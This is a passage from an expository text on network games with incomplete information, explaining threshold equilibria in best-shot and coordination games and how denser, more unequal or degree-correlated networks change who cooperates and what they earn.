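In the middle equilibrium, a player with 4 links expects two cooperating neighbours and earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. A player with 2 links expects only one and would earn 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 by cooperating. The players with 2 links cannot be the only ones who cooperate in equilibrium, because q would again be 1/2 and each of them would lose 0.2. But when players know the whole network, a group of players with few links can cooperate while a group with more links does not.

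When players don't know the network, the coordination game therefore loses some equilibria but keeps universal cooperation and two others that are worse for the players. Sundararajan (2004), in *Local network effects and complex network structure*, studies a related game in which people decide whether to adopt a product that is more useful when their contacts have it. He ranks the symmetric equilibria by the probability that a neighbour adopts and finds that everyone is better off in the higher ones. Only the highest is coalition-proof, meaning roughly that no group of players could profitably agree to leave it and then keep to their agreement. The table shows the same ranking, except that players with 2 links get 0 in both lower equilibria.

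There are two more equilibria if players can randomise. In one, players with 4 links cooperate with probability 5/6 and the others never do, which makes q = 5/12. In the other, all players with 4 links cooperate and players with 2 links do so with probability 2/3, which makes q = 5/6. Both are unstable. In the first, if players expect slightly more than 5/12 of their neighbours to cooperate, all those with 4 links will cooperate and q rises to 1/2, but if they expect slightly less, all of them will stop and q falls to 0. Jackson and Yariv (2007), in *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games*, call such equilibria tipping points. The three equilibria in the table are stable, because play returns to them after a small disturbance. In a population that starts with no cooperation, q would have to pass 5/12 before cooperation could sustain itself and 5/6 before everybody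 joined.

### Why an equilibrium exists and why behaviour sorts by degree

The two examples follow from general results, which Galeotti and colleagues state as four propositions. By Proposition 1, a symmetric equilibrium always exists, and at least one is monotone in degree if the gain from cooperating changes with degree in a consistent direction. With substitutes, the gain must fall as degree rises whenever the other players' cooperation falls with degree. With complements, the gain must rise with degree whenever the others' cooperation does. Property A and independence together guarantee this condition.

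The proof uses only strategies that are monotone in degree. If everyone else follows such a strategy, a player always has a best reply that is monotone in the same direction. Any average of two monotone strategies is also monotone, as is the limit of any sequence of them. A standard fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some monotone strategy is a best reply to itself, and therefore a symmetric equilibrium, but does not show how to find it.

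With complements, there is always an equilibrium without randomising. One way to find it is to start with everyone cooperating and let players drop out when they would earn more by not cooperating. In the population with 2 and 4 links, suppose that c is 0.7 instead of 0.5. A player with 2 links earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 even when both neighbours cooperate, and so drops out. Players with 4 links then expect only two cooperating neighbours, so they would also earn −0.1 and drop out, leaving only the equilibrium in which nobody cooperates. Each departure makes cooperating less attractive to the rest, so nobody wants to return and the process must stop. With substitutes, departures make cooperating more attractive, so players who have left may want to return and the process need not stop.

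Proposition 1 allows for other equilibria that are not monotone. Proposition 2 rules them out if neighbours' degrees are independent, Property A holds and the game has strict complements or strict substitutes. "Strict" means that each additional cooperating neighbour changes the gain from cooperating.

Under independence, a player with 3 links and a player with 4 expect the same of their first three neighbours. If the fourth neighbour chooses 0, the two players are in identical positions, by Property A. If the fourth neighbour cooperates, then with strict complements the player with 4 links gains more from cooperating. So if the player with 3 links is willing to cooperate, and neighbours cooperate at least sometimes, the player with 4 links strictly prefers to. With strict substitutes, a cooperating fourth neighbour makes cooperating less attractive. Under the same condition, if the player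 with 4 links is willing to cooperate, the player with 3 strictly prefers to.

The best-shot game does not meet the strict condition, because once one neighbour has a ladder, a second neighbour with one does not change the gain from buying. Galeotti and colleagues nevertheless apply Propositions 2 and 4 to this game, and their conclusion is correct. The expected gain, (1 − q)^d − c, still falls strictly with degree, because an extra neighbour always has some chance of being the only cooperator.

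### Why substitutes leave a single threshold

According to Proposition 4, a game of substitutes with two actions has exactly one equilibrium in which cooperation does not rise with degree, and it takes the form of a threshold. To prove this by contradiction, suppose there were two such equilibria, with thresholds 3 and 5. A player with 4 links would strictly prefer not to cooperate when the threshold is 3 but would be willing to cooperate when it is 5. However, neighbours cooperate at least as often when the threshold is 5, and with substitutes, more cooperation by neighbours makes cooperating less attractive, so the player cannot be more willing to cooperate there.

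In the best-shot game under independence, the same reasoning also determines the probability that players at the threshold cooperate. If one equilibrium had q = 0.2 and another had q = 0.3, players of every degree would gain less from cooperating in the second. They would therefore cooperate no more often than in the first, so q could not be higher. Since independence makes every symmetric equilibrium of this game a threshold equilibrium, there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

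Jackson and Zenou draw this as a curve. For every possible q, let Φ(q) be the chance that a neighbour cooperates when all players best-reply to q. Equilibria are the points where Φ(q) = q, which is where the curve meets the diagonal. With substitutes, Φ falls as q rises, so it can cross the diagonal only once. With complements, Φ rises and may cross it several times. In the coordination example, Φ is 0 when q is below 5/12, 1/2 when q is between 5/12 and 5/6, and 1 when q is above 5/6. Its flat parts meet the diagonal at 0, 1/2 and 1, and its jumps cross the diagonal at the tipping points, 5/12 and 5/6.

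A unique equilibrium strategy still allows many outcomes. In the population with 2 and 10 links, the strategy determines who buys a ladder, but chance determines who is linked to whom. Some players with 10 links will have no cooperating neighbour, and some linked pairs will both have bought a ladder. Players may therefore regret their choice once they see the network, which never happens in a Nash equilibrium under complete information.

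### Better-connected players earn at least as much

Both games have positive externalities: a player is never worse off when a neighbour cooperates. Proposition 3 shows that expected payoffs then never fall with degree, as long as Property A holds and cooperation never falls with degree under complements or rises with degree under substitutes. Under independence, the argument is short. A player with 4 links can copy what a player with 3 links does. Copying earns the same payoff if the fourth neighbour chooses 0 and at least as much if the fourth neighbour cooperates, and the player's best reply does at least as well as copying.

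Players with more links earn more in both games, but they do more in the coordination game and less in the best-shot game. In the coordination example, players with 4 links earn 0.7 and players with 2 links earn 0.1. In the best-shot population with 2 and 10 links, players with 2 links buy ladders and earn 0.6, while players with 10 links buy none and earn 0.84 on average. The players with the fewest links therefore bear the whole cost of provision and earn the least, which would matter to a planner concerned about fairness.

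This regularity does not hold under complete information, as the two equilibria on the star show. The proposition also holds only on average. For example, a player with 10 links and no cooperating neighbour gets 0, less than any player with 2 links gets.

### When it is reasonable to consider only symmetric equilibria

These results concern equilibria in which players with the same degree use the same strategy. Galeotti and colleagues argue that every equilibrium has this form if the population is very large, the network forms without regard to players' identities, and the payoff is strictly concave in the player's own action. Any two given players are then almost never neighbours, so two players with the same degree face practically the same probabilities over their neighbours' actions. Strict concavity means that only one action is best given those probabilities, so both players choose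 it.

The best-shot and coordination games meet only the condition on the population. With two actions, a player can be indifferent, and two indifferent players may choose differently. This matters little in a large best-shot population, because everybody still faces the same q, and the argument that the equilibrium value of q is unique does not require players of the same degree to behave alike. Only players at the threshold can behave differently from others of the same degree, and their neighbours are unaffected by whether each of them randomises or a fixed share always cooperates.

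The restriction to symmetric equilibria matters more in a small group. If two households have only each other for neighbours, there is an equilibrium in which one buys a ladder and the other borrows it, but it is not symmetric, because the two have the same degree and act differently. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both randomise and sometimes end up with no ladder. That prediction is plausible for strangers who have no way of settling whose turn it is, but it seems wrong for two families who have lived side by side for years.

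Assuming symmetry does not by itself remove the multiplicity found under complete information. On the star with five outer players, both equilibria are symmetric, because all the outer players act alike in each. Galeotti and colleagues point out that only the equilibrium in which the centre does not contribute survives when players know just their own degrees. A calculation supports this when neighbours' degrees are independent. Five sixths of the players have 1 link and one sixth have 5, so a neighbour is equally likely to have either degree. If only players with 1 link buy, q is 1/2. With c = 0.4, buying is worthwhile for them, because their chance of finding no ladder is 1/2, which is more than 0.4. It is not worthwhile for a player with 5 links, whose chance of finding no ladder is only 1/32. This result depends partly on independence. If the players knew that their network was a star,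 a player's degree would reveal their exact position, and both equilibria would return.

### Does the answer depend on the information assumed?

Economists had already used a lack of information to reduce the number of equilibria. In global games, players observe a payoff with a little noise, which can be enough to leave one reasonable action where there had been two. Weinstein and Yildiz show in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (2007) that which action remains depends on the exact form of uncertainty the modeller introduces.

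They illustrate this with a game by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each decide whether to attack. A player who attacks gets θ if the other attacks too and θ − 1 if not, and a player who doesn't attack gets 0. Suppose θ is 0.4. If both players know this, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end, then both attacking and neither attacking are equilibria. A player should attack only if the other is at least 60 per cent likely to attack.

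Now suppose that θ could also have been −0.4, with equal probability, in which case attacking is never worthwhile. Only player 1 sees the value. If it is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message, and the two computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost, which happens to each message with probability 1/2. If player 2 receives nothing, the chance that θ is −0.4 is 2/3, so player 2 does not attack. If player 1 has sent a message and heard nothing back, the chance that it never arrived is 2/3, so player 1 does not attack either. The same reasoning applies however many messages have gone through. Each player thinks it 2/3 likely that the other is one message behind, so nobody attacks.

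If the alternative value is 1.2 instead of −0.4, attacking is always the better choice in the alternative case, and the same reasoning leads every player to attack. After a hundred messages, both players in both versions are confident that θ is 0.4, that the other knows it, and so on through a hundred levels. Yet the only reasonable action is to attack when the alternative is 1.2 and not to attack when it is −0.4, even though both players know that the alternative is false.

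Weinstein and Yildiz prove that this holds generally. An action is rationalizable if a player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, that the others believe the same of everyone else, and so on. When a player has several rationalizable actions, each one is the only rationalizable action under some beliefs nearly identical to the player's original ones. A theorist who selects one equilibrium by adding some uncertainty could therefore have selected a different one by adding another kind of uncertainty.

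In the best-shot game under complete information, both buying and not buying are rationalizable for each of two neighbouring households. A household might buy because it expects its neighbour not to, and it might expect that because it thinks its neighbour expects it to buy. Suitable small doubts about costs could make either action the only reasonable one.

Galeotti and colleagues reply that network games offer "a natural way to introduce incomplete information that eliminates this ambiguity". The players in their model are uncertain because they act before they know who their neighbours will be, not because a little noise has been added to a known network to pick one of its equilibria. Weinstein and Yildiz exempt such situations from their criticism, which concerns cases where a modeller invents a stage at which players receive private information, in order to describe beliefs that did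 not arise that way. If people really do learn something privately, and everyone knows how likely each possibility was, Weinstein and Yildiz regard the usual method as the natural one.

The reply suits a person choosing a vaccination before the winter, or a student choosing a language before meeting any colleagues. It does not suit four households on a lane who can see each other's sheds, because they still face the many equilibria of complete information. The reply also assumes that costs and the degree distribution are common knowledge. This requirement is a little weaker than it sounds, because under independence a player needs to know only q, and people who have dealt with many neighbours may have a fair estimate of it.

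Later work has narrowed the objection. The theorem of Weinstein and Yildiz assumes that every action could turn out to be best whatever the others do. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, argues that this is often too strong, since it amounts to dropping every assumption about payoffs that the players share. In the best-shot game, it would mean allowing for households that want a second ladder even when they can borrow one, and others that would never buy at any price. If everyone knows that the cost lies between 0 and 1, the theorem as stated does not apply.

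Two papers by Kets examine how wrong the players' common view of the network can be before the predictions change. *Beliefs in Network Games* (2008) shows that two such views lead to similar predictions only if they give similar probabilities to every event involving a player and their neighbours. This is not sufficient, and a further condition concerns what players think about their neighbours' beliefs. The later *Robustness of equilibria in anonymous local games* finds that the conditions are weaker than for games in general if each player's payoff depends on few others and one considers only symmetric equilibria. This supports the threshold result in sparse networks, where people have few neighbours relative to the population.

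Complements and substitutes may also differ in how robust their predictions are. Ui (2025) considers an analyst who knows players' beliefs only approximately and may have missed correlations in their information. He looks for predictions that hold in all nearby games, allowing outcomes in which actions are more closely coordinated than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium permits. For a class of games with complements, any such prediction is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, but in other classes it need not be. The best-shot game is one of substitutes, so this result does not guarantee that a robust prediction would be the threshold equilibrium.

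Even a correct Bayes-Nash prediction may be a poor guide to behaviour when players know the whole network. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) studies a coordination game in which players differ in degree and in how much cooperation they require before joining in. The game's Bayes-Nash equilibria resemble a mean-field approximation, which replaces each neighbour with an average one. They are not representative of the many equilibria that exist when players know the whole network, so an analyst cannot use the threshold equilibrium to describe those.

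## Theory of denser and more unequal networks: who cooperates then

The threshold equilibrium depends on how many links a player's neighbours are likely to have. It can therefore change when a network becomes denser, or when it becomes more unequal, with some players gaining links and others losing them. Galeotti and colleagues study both changes for players who know only their own degree.

### Comparing two networks

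Economists use first-order stochastic dominance to say that one network is denser than another. One degree distribution dominates another if, for every number k, the share of players with more than k links is at least as large under the first as under the second. If two populations of the same size are each lined up in order of degree, the first dominates when every player in it has at least as many links as the player in the same place in the second. A higher average degree is not enough for dominance. If half the players have 1 link and half have 9, the average is 5, but this population does not dominate one where every player has 2, because half of its players have fewer than 2.

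A player's best choice depends on their neighbours, so Galeotti and colleagues compare neighbour-degree distributions. Adding links to the population does not guarantee that the new neighbour-degree distribution dominates the old one. In their example, half the players have 2 links and half have 10, and then the players with 2 links gain six more each. Nobody loses a link, so the new degree distribution dominates the old one. But the chance that a random link leads to a player with 10 links falls from five in six to five in nine, because the other players now have a larger share of the link ends. This fall rules out dominance between the neighbour-degree distributions.

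### Best-shot game: better-connected neighbours cooperate less

Proposition 5 concerns games of substitutes with two actions. If the new neighbour-degree distribution dominates the old one, the threshold does not fall, so players of any given degree cooperate at least as much as before. A neighbour, however, is no more likely to cooperate.

The curve Φ shows why these two results are consistent in the best-shot game when neighbours' degrees are independent. Φ(q) is the chance that a neighbour cooperates when everyone best-replies to q, and for any q the cooperators are the players with few links. If neighbours have more links, fewer of them belong to that group, so Φ is lower. Because Φ decreases in q, this shift moves its crossing with the diagonal to the left, so q falls. The chance that none of d neighbours cooperates, (1 − q)^d, then rises for every d, so some players who used to free-ride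 may start to cooperate. They cannot bring q all the way back to its old level, because at that level they would want to free-ride again.

Galeotti and colleagues illustrate this with c = 25/64, or about 0.39. At first, each neighbour is equally likely to have 1 or 2 links. Players with 1 link cooperate and players with 2 do not, so the chance q that a neighbour cooperates is 1/2. The chance that no neighbour has a ladder is 1/2 for a player with 1 link, which is more than c, and 1/4 for a player with 2 links, which is less.

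Neighbours then become equally likely to have 2 or 3 links. In this case, players with 2 links cooperate three quarters of the time and players with 3 never do. The threshold has risen from 1 to 2, but the chance that a neighbour cooperates has fallen from 1/2 to 3/8.

The share of the whole population that cooperates also falls. Neighbours are at first equally likely to have 1 or 2 links, which requires twice as many players with 1 link as with 2, so two thirds of the population cooperate. After the change, 45 per cent do.

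The same thing happens in the large random network with c = 0.4. When players have 4 links on average, those with 3 or fewer cooperate, q is 0.24 and 43 per cent of the population cooperate. If the average doubles to 8, those with 5 or fewer cooperate, and players with 6 links do so 46 per cent of the time. But so few players now have 6 links or fewer that q falls to 0.14, and only 25 per cent of the population cooperate.

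Under Proposition 5, the total number of cooperators can rise even as q falls. Let c be 1/2, and let half the players have 1 link and half have 2. Those with 1 link cooperate, so half the population does, and q is 1/3. Now let two thirds of players have 2 links and one third have 10. The players with 2 links cooperate, since the chance that neither neighbour has a ladder is (5/7)^2 = 0.51, which is above c, and the others free-ride. Two thirds of the population now cooperates, but q has fallen to 2/7, because most links lead to the players who have 10. Counting vaccinated people, for example, would therefore not show how well protected a typical person's contacts are.

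### Adding links to the least connected players

Neighbours may become more likely to cooperate when the players with the fewest links gain more. Suppose c is 0.4, half the players have 1 link and half have 10. The players with 1 link buy ladders, but they account for only one link end in eleven, so q is 0.09. If each of them gains a second link, they still buy ladders, and q rises to 1/6. The chance that a player with 10 links has a neighbour with a ladder rises from 61 to 84 per cent. This does not contradict Proposition 5, because the share of neighbours with 10 links falls from 10/11 to 5/6.

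Proposition 6 covers some of the changes that dominance does not. It assumes that neighbours' degrees are independent, and compares the share of neighbours in the new network whose degree is at or below the old threshold with the share in the old network whose degree was strictly below it. If the first share is no larger than the second, the threshold does not fall and a neighbour is no more likely to cooperate.

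To see why, suppose the threshold fell. Every cooperator in the new network would then have a degree below the old threshold, so by the condition, a neighbour would be no more likely to cooperate than before. A player at the old threshold would therefore still be willing to cooperate, so the threshold could not have fallen.

The condition holds when players with 2 links gain six more. With c = 0.4, a player with up to 5 links would have cooperated in the old network, so the threshold is 5, although nobody had 3, 4 or 5 links. One neighbour in six had fewer than 5 links before, and none has 5 or fewer now. In the new equilibrium, players with 8 links cooperate 24 per cent of the time and players with 10 links never cooperate. The chance that a neighbour cooperates falls from 0.17 to 0.11, and the share of cooperators in the population from 50 to 12 per cent.

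### Best-shot game: the same number of links, shared less equally

A mean-preserving spread makes a distribution more unequal without changing its average, as when some players gain links and others lose the same number. Let c be 1/2 and suppose first that everybody has 2 links. In equilibrium, they can't all cooperate or all decline to, so they must be indifferent between the two, which requires (1 − q)^2 = 1/2. Each cooperates with probability 0.293 and earns 0.5.

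Now suppose that half the players have 1 link and half have 3. A neighbour has 1 link with probability 1/4, so if only the players with 1 link cooperate, q is 0.25. A player with 1 link has a 0.75 chance of finding no ladder and so prefers to buy one. A player with 3 links has a 0.42 chance and prefers not to. Half the population now cooperates instead of 29 per cent, but each neighbour is less likely to cooperate because the cooperators are the players with the fewest links.

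The effect on neighbours depends on the cost c. If c is 0.7, players who all have 2 links cooperate with probability 0.16. After the same spread, the players with 1 link still cooperate and the others do not, so q is again 0.25, but this is now higher than before. When ladders are expensive, equally connected players buy so few that everybody is more likely to find one if the players with 1 link have reason to buy their own.

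Proposition 6 does not apply to this spread. When everybody has 2 links, the threshold is 2 and no neighbour has fewer than 2 links. After the spread, a quarter of neighbours have 2 links or fewer, so the proposition's condition fails, and the threshold falls. Galeotti and colleagues suggest using the proposition for a "strong" spread, which adds players below some degree L and above some degree H and removes them in between. Its implication then depends on where the threshold lies relative to L and H.

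The table collects the cases with c = 1/2 and adds one in which everyone has 3 links.

| Links in the population | Chance that a neighbour cooperates | Share of population cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half have 1, half have 2 | 0.333 | 50% | 0.53 |
| Two thirds have 2, one third have 10 | 0.286 | 67% | 0.66 |
| Everyone has 2 | 0.293 | 29% | 0.50 |
| Half have 1, half have 3 | 0.250 | 50% | 0.54 |
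| Everyone has 3 | 0.206 | 21% | 0.50 |

### Who gains in the best-shot game

Under independence, q falls or stays the same when neighbours are better connected. The payoff from relying on neighbours therefore cannot rise, and the payoff from buying a ladder is still 1 − c, so nobody whose own degree stays the same can gain. In the example with c = 25/64, a player with 2 links free-rides at first and gets a payoff of 0.75, which falls to 0.61 after the change.

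The average payoff can still rise, because some players now have more links and better-connected players earn more. It rises from 0.656 to 0.668 in that example, and from 0.69 to 0.70 in the random network when the average number of links doubles.

Adding links can also lower the average payoff. Suppose half the players have 1 link, half have 3, and c = 1/2. If everybody in the first half gets two more links, the average payoff drops from 0.54 to 0.50. Before the change, the players with 1 link bought ladders and the others often borrowed them. Once all players have 3 links, each has to be indifferent between buying and not buying, so each expects exactly 1 − c, the payoff from buying.

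No player expects to earn less than 1 − c, so an equally connected population has the lowest possible average payoff. Inequality raises the average because it determines who will buy. But all of the gain goes to players with many links. Players with 1 link earn 0.5 whether or not the others have become better connected.

This argument in favour of inequality applies only to players who can't see the network. If households on a ring road, each with 2 neighbours, knew the network, they could settle on an equilibrium in which every third household buys. With c = 1/2, their average payoff would be 0.83, which is higher than in any row of the table.

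### Coordination game: denser networks make more cooperation possible

With complements, if the new neighbour-degree distribution dominates the old one, neighbours tend to be better connected. By Proposition 7, for every old equilibrium in which cooperation does not fall with degree, there is then a new equilibrium in which players of every degree cooperate at least as much. The proof starts from the old equilibrium and lets players respond to the new network. Their neighbours are now more likely to be the well-connected players who cooperate, so some players start cooperating. That makes cooperating more attractive to others, and nobody who starts cooperating has a reason to stop.

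In the example with α = 0.3 and c = 0.5, half of all neighbours have 4 links, and in the partial equilibrium only players with 4 links cooperate. If 90 per cent of neighbours had 4 links instead, a player with 2 links would expect 1.8 cooperating neighbours even if only players with 4 links cooperated. This is more than the 1.67 needed, so players with 2 links would cooperate too. The partial equilibrium would no longer exist, and the process would lead to universal cooperation.

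The switch happens when players with 4 links make up more than 5/6 of neighbours, or 5/7 of the population. At exactly 5/6, players with 2 links are indifferent. If players with 4 links make up less than 5/12 of neighbours, they cannot sustain cooperation among themselves, so in equilibrium either everybody cooperates or nobody does. Partial cooperation in which the well-connected cooperate therefore exists only when players with 4 links make up between about 26 and 71 per cent of the population.

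Proposition 7 is about which equilibria exist and does not predict which one players will reach. Nobody cooperating remains an equilibrium however dense the network becomes, because a lone cooperator always earns −c. If nobody in a profession speaks a language, students with many future contacts have no more reason to learn it than students with few.

Proposition 8 covers payoffs in games with positive externalities. If both the population and the neighbours become better connected in the sense of dominance, then for every old equilibrium of the kind in Proposition 7 there is a new one with at least as high an average payoff. Players of each degree gain because their neighbours cooperate more, and more players have the high degrees that earn most.

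The result holds only if both conditions are met. Suppose everybody has 2 links and cooperates, earning 0.1. Then nine tenths of the players lose all their links, while the remaining tenth end up with 4 each. Every remaining neighbour now has more links than before, and the players who still have neighbours earn 0.7, but the average payoff falls to 0.07.

Proposition 9, the counterpart of Proposition 6, assumes independence and two actions. It compares the share of neighbours in the new network whose degree is above the old threshold with the share in the old network whose degree was at or above it. If the first share is at least as large, the new network has an equilibrium with a threshold no higher than before and with neighbours who cooperate at least as often. For example, suppose α is 0.3 and c is 0.7 in the population with 2 and 10 links. Players with 2 links can never gain enough to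 cooperate, but those with 10 can sustain cooperation among themselves, and a player with 3 links would be willing to join them, so the threshold is 3. If the players with 2 links get six more each, all neighbours have more than 3 links, compared with five sixths who had 3 or more before. The condition holds, and the new network has an equilibrium in which everybody cooperates, even though the neighbour-degree distributions are not ranked by dominance.

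Inequality can increase or reduce cooperation in the coordination game. If everyone has 2 links and the cost of cooperating, c, is 0.5, universal cooperation is an equilibrium in which each player earns 0.1. If half the players have 1 link and half have 3, those with 1 link can never gain enough from cooperating to cover the cost. Those with 3 links still cooperate and earn 0.175, so the share of cooperators falls from all to half and the average payoff falls to about 0.09. If c is 0.65, only the unequal network has any cooperators, because players with 2 links would lose by cooperating even if everybody cooperated, whereas players with 3 links can cooperate and earn 0.025.

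Jackson and Yariv (2006) explain in *Social Networks and the Diffusion of Economic Behavior* that a more unequal network has more people with many friends, who adopt a new behaviour early and pass it on, but also more people with few friends, who are harder to convince. Which group matters more depends on how quickly the inclination to adopt rises with the number of friends.

### Tipping points when costs differ

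In the coordination examples above, all players of the same degree have the same cost, so they switch together and equilibria appear or vanish suddenly. In *Diffusion of Behavior and Equilibrium Properties in Network Games*, Jackson and Yariv let costs vary from person to person and follow behaviour over time. In each period, every player best-replies to the previous period's behaviour, as if their neighbours were drawn at random from the population. The steady states of this process are the equilibria of the one-shot game.

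Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Diffusion, Strategic Interaction, and Social Structure*, write the condition for a resting point as

q = the sum over all degrees d of Q(d) × F(d, q)

Here F(d, q) is the share of players with d links whose cost is low enough that they gain from cooperating when each neighbour cooperates with probability q. The right-hand side is again the curve Φ, which has no sudden jumps if costs vary smoothly. An equilibrium is stable if the curve crosses the diagonal from above, and a tipping point if it crosses from below.

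Anything that raises the whole curve moves stable equilibria up and tipping points down, so cooperation becomes easier to start and ends up more widespread. Better-connected neighbours raise the curve if players with more links are more inclined to cooperate. Higher costs lower it and have the opposite effect. A large enough shift removes some equilibria.

The shape of F also limits the number of equilibria. If some players would cooperate even when nobody else did, and F rises with q at a diminishing rate, there is at most one equilibrium. If nobody would cooperate alone, and F always curves the same way, there are at most two, one of which has no cooperation. Several levels of partial cooperation therefore require a more irregular pattern of costs and benefits, such as the two sharp steps in the example with 2 and 4 links.

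Jackson and Yariv (2005), in *Diffusion on Social Networks*, calculate the tipping point for a special case. A cooperator with d links gets v × g(d) × (the share of neighbours who cooperate) − c. The function g determines how much having many links matters. If g(d) = d, the payoff depends on the number of cooperating neighbours, as in the coordination game. The ratio v/c differs between players and is spread evenly between 0 and b. A player cooperates if v/c is at least 1/(g(d) × q). Adding up over all neighbours, the chance that a neighbour cooperates in the next period is

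1 − γ/q, where γ = (1/b) × the sum over all d of Q(d)/g(d)

This works as long as some players of every degree cooperate. The process is at rest when q × (1 − q) = γ, which has two solutions if γ is below 1/4:

q = (1 − √(1 − 4γ))/2 and q = (1 + √(1 − 4γ))/2

The lower one is the tipping point and the higher one is the level that cooperation reaches if it gets past the tipping point.

Suppose g(d) = d, b = 2, and neighbours are equally likely to have 2 or 4 links. Then γ is 3/16, the tipping point is 25 per cent and the higher resting point is 75 per cent. If 30 per cent of neighbours cooperate at the start, the share rises to 37.5, 50, 62.5 and 70 per cent and approaches 75. Growth is slow at first, then faster, then slow again. Researchers often find this S-shaped curve when a new product or technology spreads. If only 20 per cent cooperate at the start, the share falls to 19, 17 and 12.5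 per cent, and then to zero.

If all neighbours have 4 links instead, γ falls to 1/8. The tipping point drops to 0.15 and the higher resting point rises to 0.85. An initial share of 20 per cent, which was too low before, would now be enough. But this result depends on g. If g is constant, players care only about the share of neighbours who cooperate, and better-connected neighbours change nothing. If g falls with degree, better-connected neighbours make cooperation harder to start.

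For a given average degree, γ is proportional to the population average of d/g(d), so the effect of inequality depends on how fast g grows with d. If g(d) = d, this average is 1 for any degree distribution, and a mean-preserving spread has no effect as long as some players of every degree still cooperate. If g grows more slowly than d, for example as the square root of d, a spread lowers γ and makes cooperation easier to start. If g grows faster, for example as the square of d, a spread makes cooperation harder to start. The proposition printed in the 2005 paper reverses the last two cases, but the paper's own formula for γ implies the order given here.

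The method suits complements better than substitutes, because q moves steadily in one direction with complements but may swing back and forth forever with substitutes. For example, if everybody has the same cost in the best-shot game and nobody has a ladder, everybody buys one in the next period and nobody does in the period after. Cimini and colleagues use simulations to study whether players do better when they adjust one at a time and respond to their actual neighbours.

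Treating neighbours as a random draw is exact for players who know only their degree, but an approximation for people who respond to particular friends. According to *Unstable diffusion in social networks* (2021), earlier studies found that this approximation can be inaccurate, especially when the number of links is near the level at which a new behaviour's reach changes abruptly. A method that tracks influence along individual links was always more precise. Predictions of exactly when a denser network will tip into widespread cooperation are therefore less reliable than predictions of the direction in which a change in the network will shift behaviour.

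## Where the threshold pattern breaks: linked degrees, more knowledge, other payoffs

Most of the examples so far assume that the number of links a player has is unrelated to the number its neighbours have. In real networks the two are often related. Galeotti and colleagues cite figures collected by the physicist Mark Newman, in which scientists with many coauthors tend to write with others who have many, and film actors show the same pattern. But routers with many connections tend to connect to routers with few, and the same is true of web pages.

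### Linked degrees

Galeotti and colleagues call the coauthor pattern positive neighbour affiliation and the internet pattern negative neighbour affiliation. The definitions compare k neighbours of a player who has k links with k neighbours of a player who has more. Affiliation is positive if every quantity that never falls as those neighbours' degrees rise is, on average, at least as large for the better-connected player. It is negative if every such quantity is, on average, no larger for that player. Independent degrees satisfy both definitions.

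If Property A holds (an extra neighbour who chooses 0 changes nothing), and degrees are positively affiliated in a game of complements or negatively affiliated in a game of substitutes, there is always an equilibrium in which cooperation rises with degree under complements and falls with degree under substitutes. In the coordination game, players with many links cooperate, so such a player has even more reason to cooperate if their neighbours also have many links. In the best-shot game, players with few links buy the ladders, so a player with many links can free-ride more safely if their neighbours have few.

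In the best-shot game, negative affiliation between neighbours' degrees is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation to fall with degree. Suppose half the players have 2 links, half have 10, and everybody is linked only to players with the same degree, so affiliation is positive. With c = 0.4, players in each group must be indifferent between buying a ladder and not buying one, so those with 2 links buy 37 per cent of the time and those with 10 links buy 9 per cent of the time. Cooperation still falls with degree, but better-connected players no longer earn more. Everybody has an expected payoff of 0.6, whereas players with 10 links expected 0.84 when degrees were independent.

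Other equilibria can exist even with the right sign. Galeotti and colleagues give a coordination game in which α is 1 and c is below 1, so that one cooperating neighbour is enough, and again link players only to others with the same degree. A player with 3 links then cooperates if the other players with 3 links do, regardless of what players with other degrees do, so any pattern across degrees is an equilibrium. If degrees run from 1 to 4, there are 16 patterns, and in 11 of them cooperation falls at some point as degree rises. For example, players with 1 or 3 links may cooperate while players with 2 or 4 do not.

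Substitutes can produce the same problem. *Externalities Aggregation in Network Games* (Feri and Pin, 2020) describes players who have 1 or 2 links and know only their own number of links. With probability 0.9, all of a player's neighbours have the other degree, and with probability 0.1 they all have the same degree. For example, a population of 120 could consist of 36 lines of three, 4 separate pairs and a ring of four. Neighbours' degrees are negatively affiliated, as the threshold result for substitutes requires, but the best-shot game with c = 0.4 has two equilibria in which nobody randomises.

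| Who buys a ladder | Chance that no neighbour buys (1 link) | Chance that no neighbour buys (2 links) | Payoff with 1 link | Payoff with 2 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players with 1 link | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Players with 2 links | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Buying is worthwhile when the chance that no neighbour buys is above 0.4, so nobody in either row wants to switch. A line of three is a small star, so this is close to the earlier case of players who know that their network is a star. If the players with 2 links buy, they bear the cost and earn less than the others, although the population needs only 40 ladders instead of 80. Proposition 4 allows for this, since it states only that there is a single equilibrium in which cooperation does not rise with degree. Feri and Pin's example has the same two equilibria but uses another game of substitutes, in which a cooperator with s cooperating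 neighbours gets 1/(1 + s) − 0.6.

The threshold pattern can still hold when neighbours' degrees are moderately correlated. Feri and Pin keep the same two degrees but consider complements in which each extra unit of neighbours' effort strengthens a player's incentive to exert effort by more than the last. Effort then rises with degree in every symmetric equilibrium, provided the chance that neighbours have the same degree is between one third and two thirds.

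With the wrong sign, there may be no monotone equilibrium at all. Galeotti and colleagues show this with a game of complements in which players choose any effort x between 0 and 1. With S as the total effort of the neighbours, one version of the payoff is

2(x + S) + (x + S)² − 10x²

and the best reply is (1 + S)/9. Nearly all players have 7 links. A few have 1 link, which leads to a player with 7, and equally few have 2 links, which lead only to other players with 2. This violates positive affiliation, because going from 1 link to 2 means having worse-connected neighbours.

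| Links | Total effort of neighbours | Own effort | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.167 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.143 | 0.8 |
| 7 | 3.50 | 0.500 | 21.5 |

This is the only symmetric equilibrium. Players with 2 links make less effort than players with 1, because one neighbour who makes an effort of 0.5 encourages them more than two who make 0.143 each. If the players with 2 links had neighbours with 7 links instead, they would choose an effort of 0.222, and effort would rise with degree.

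### When players infer the network from their own links

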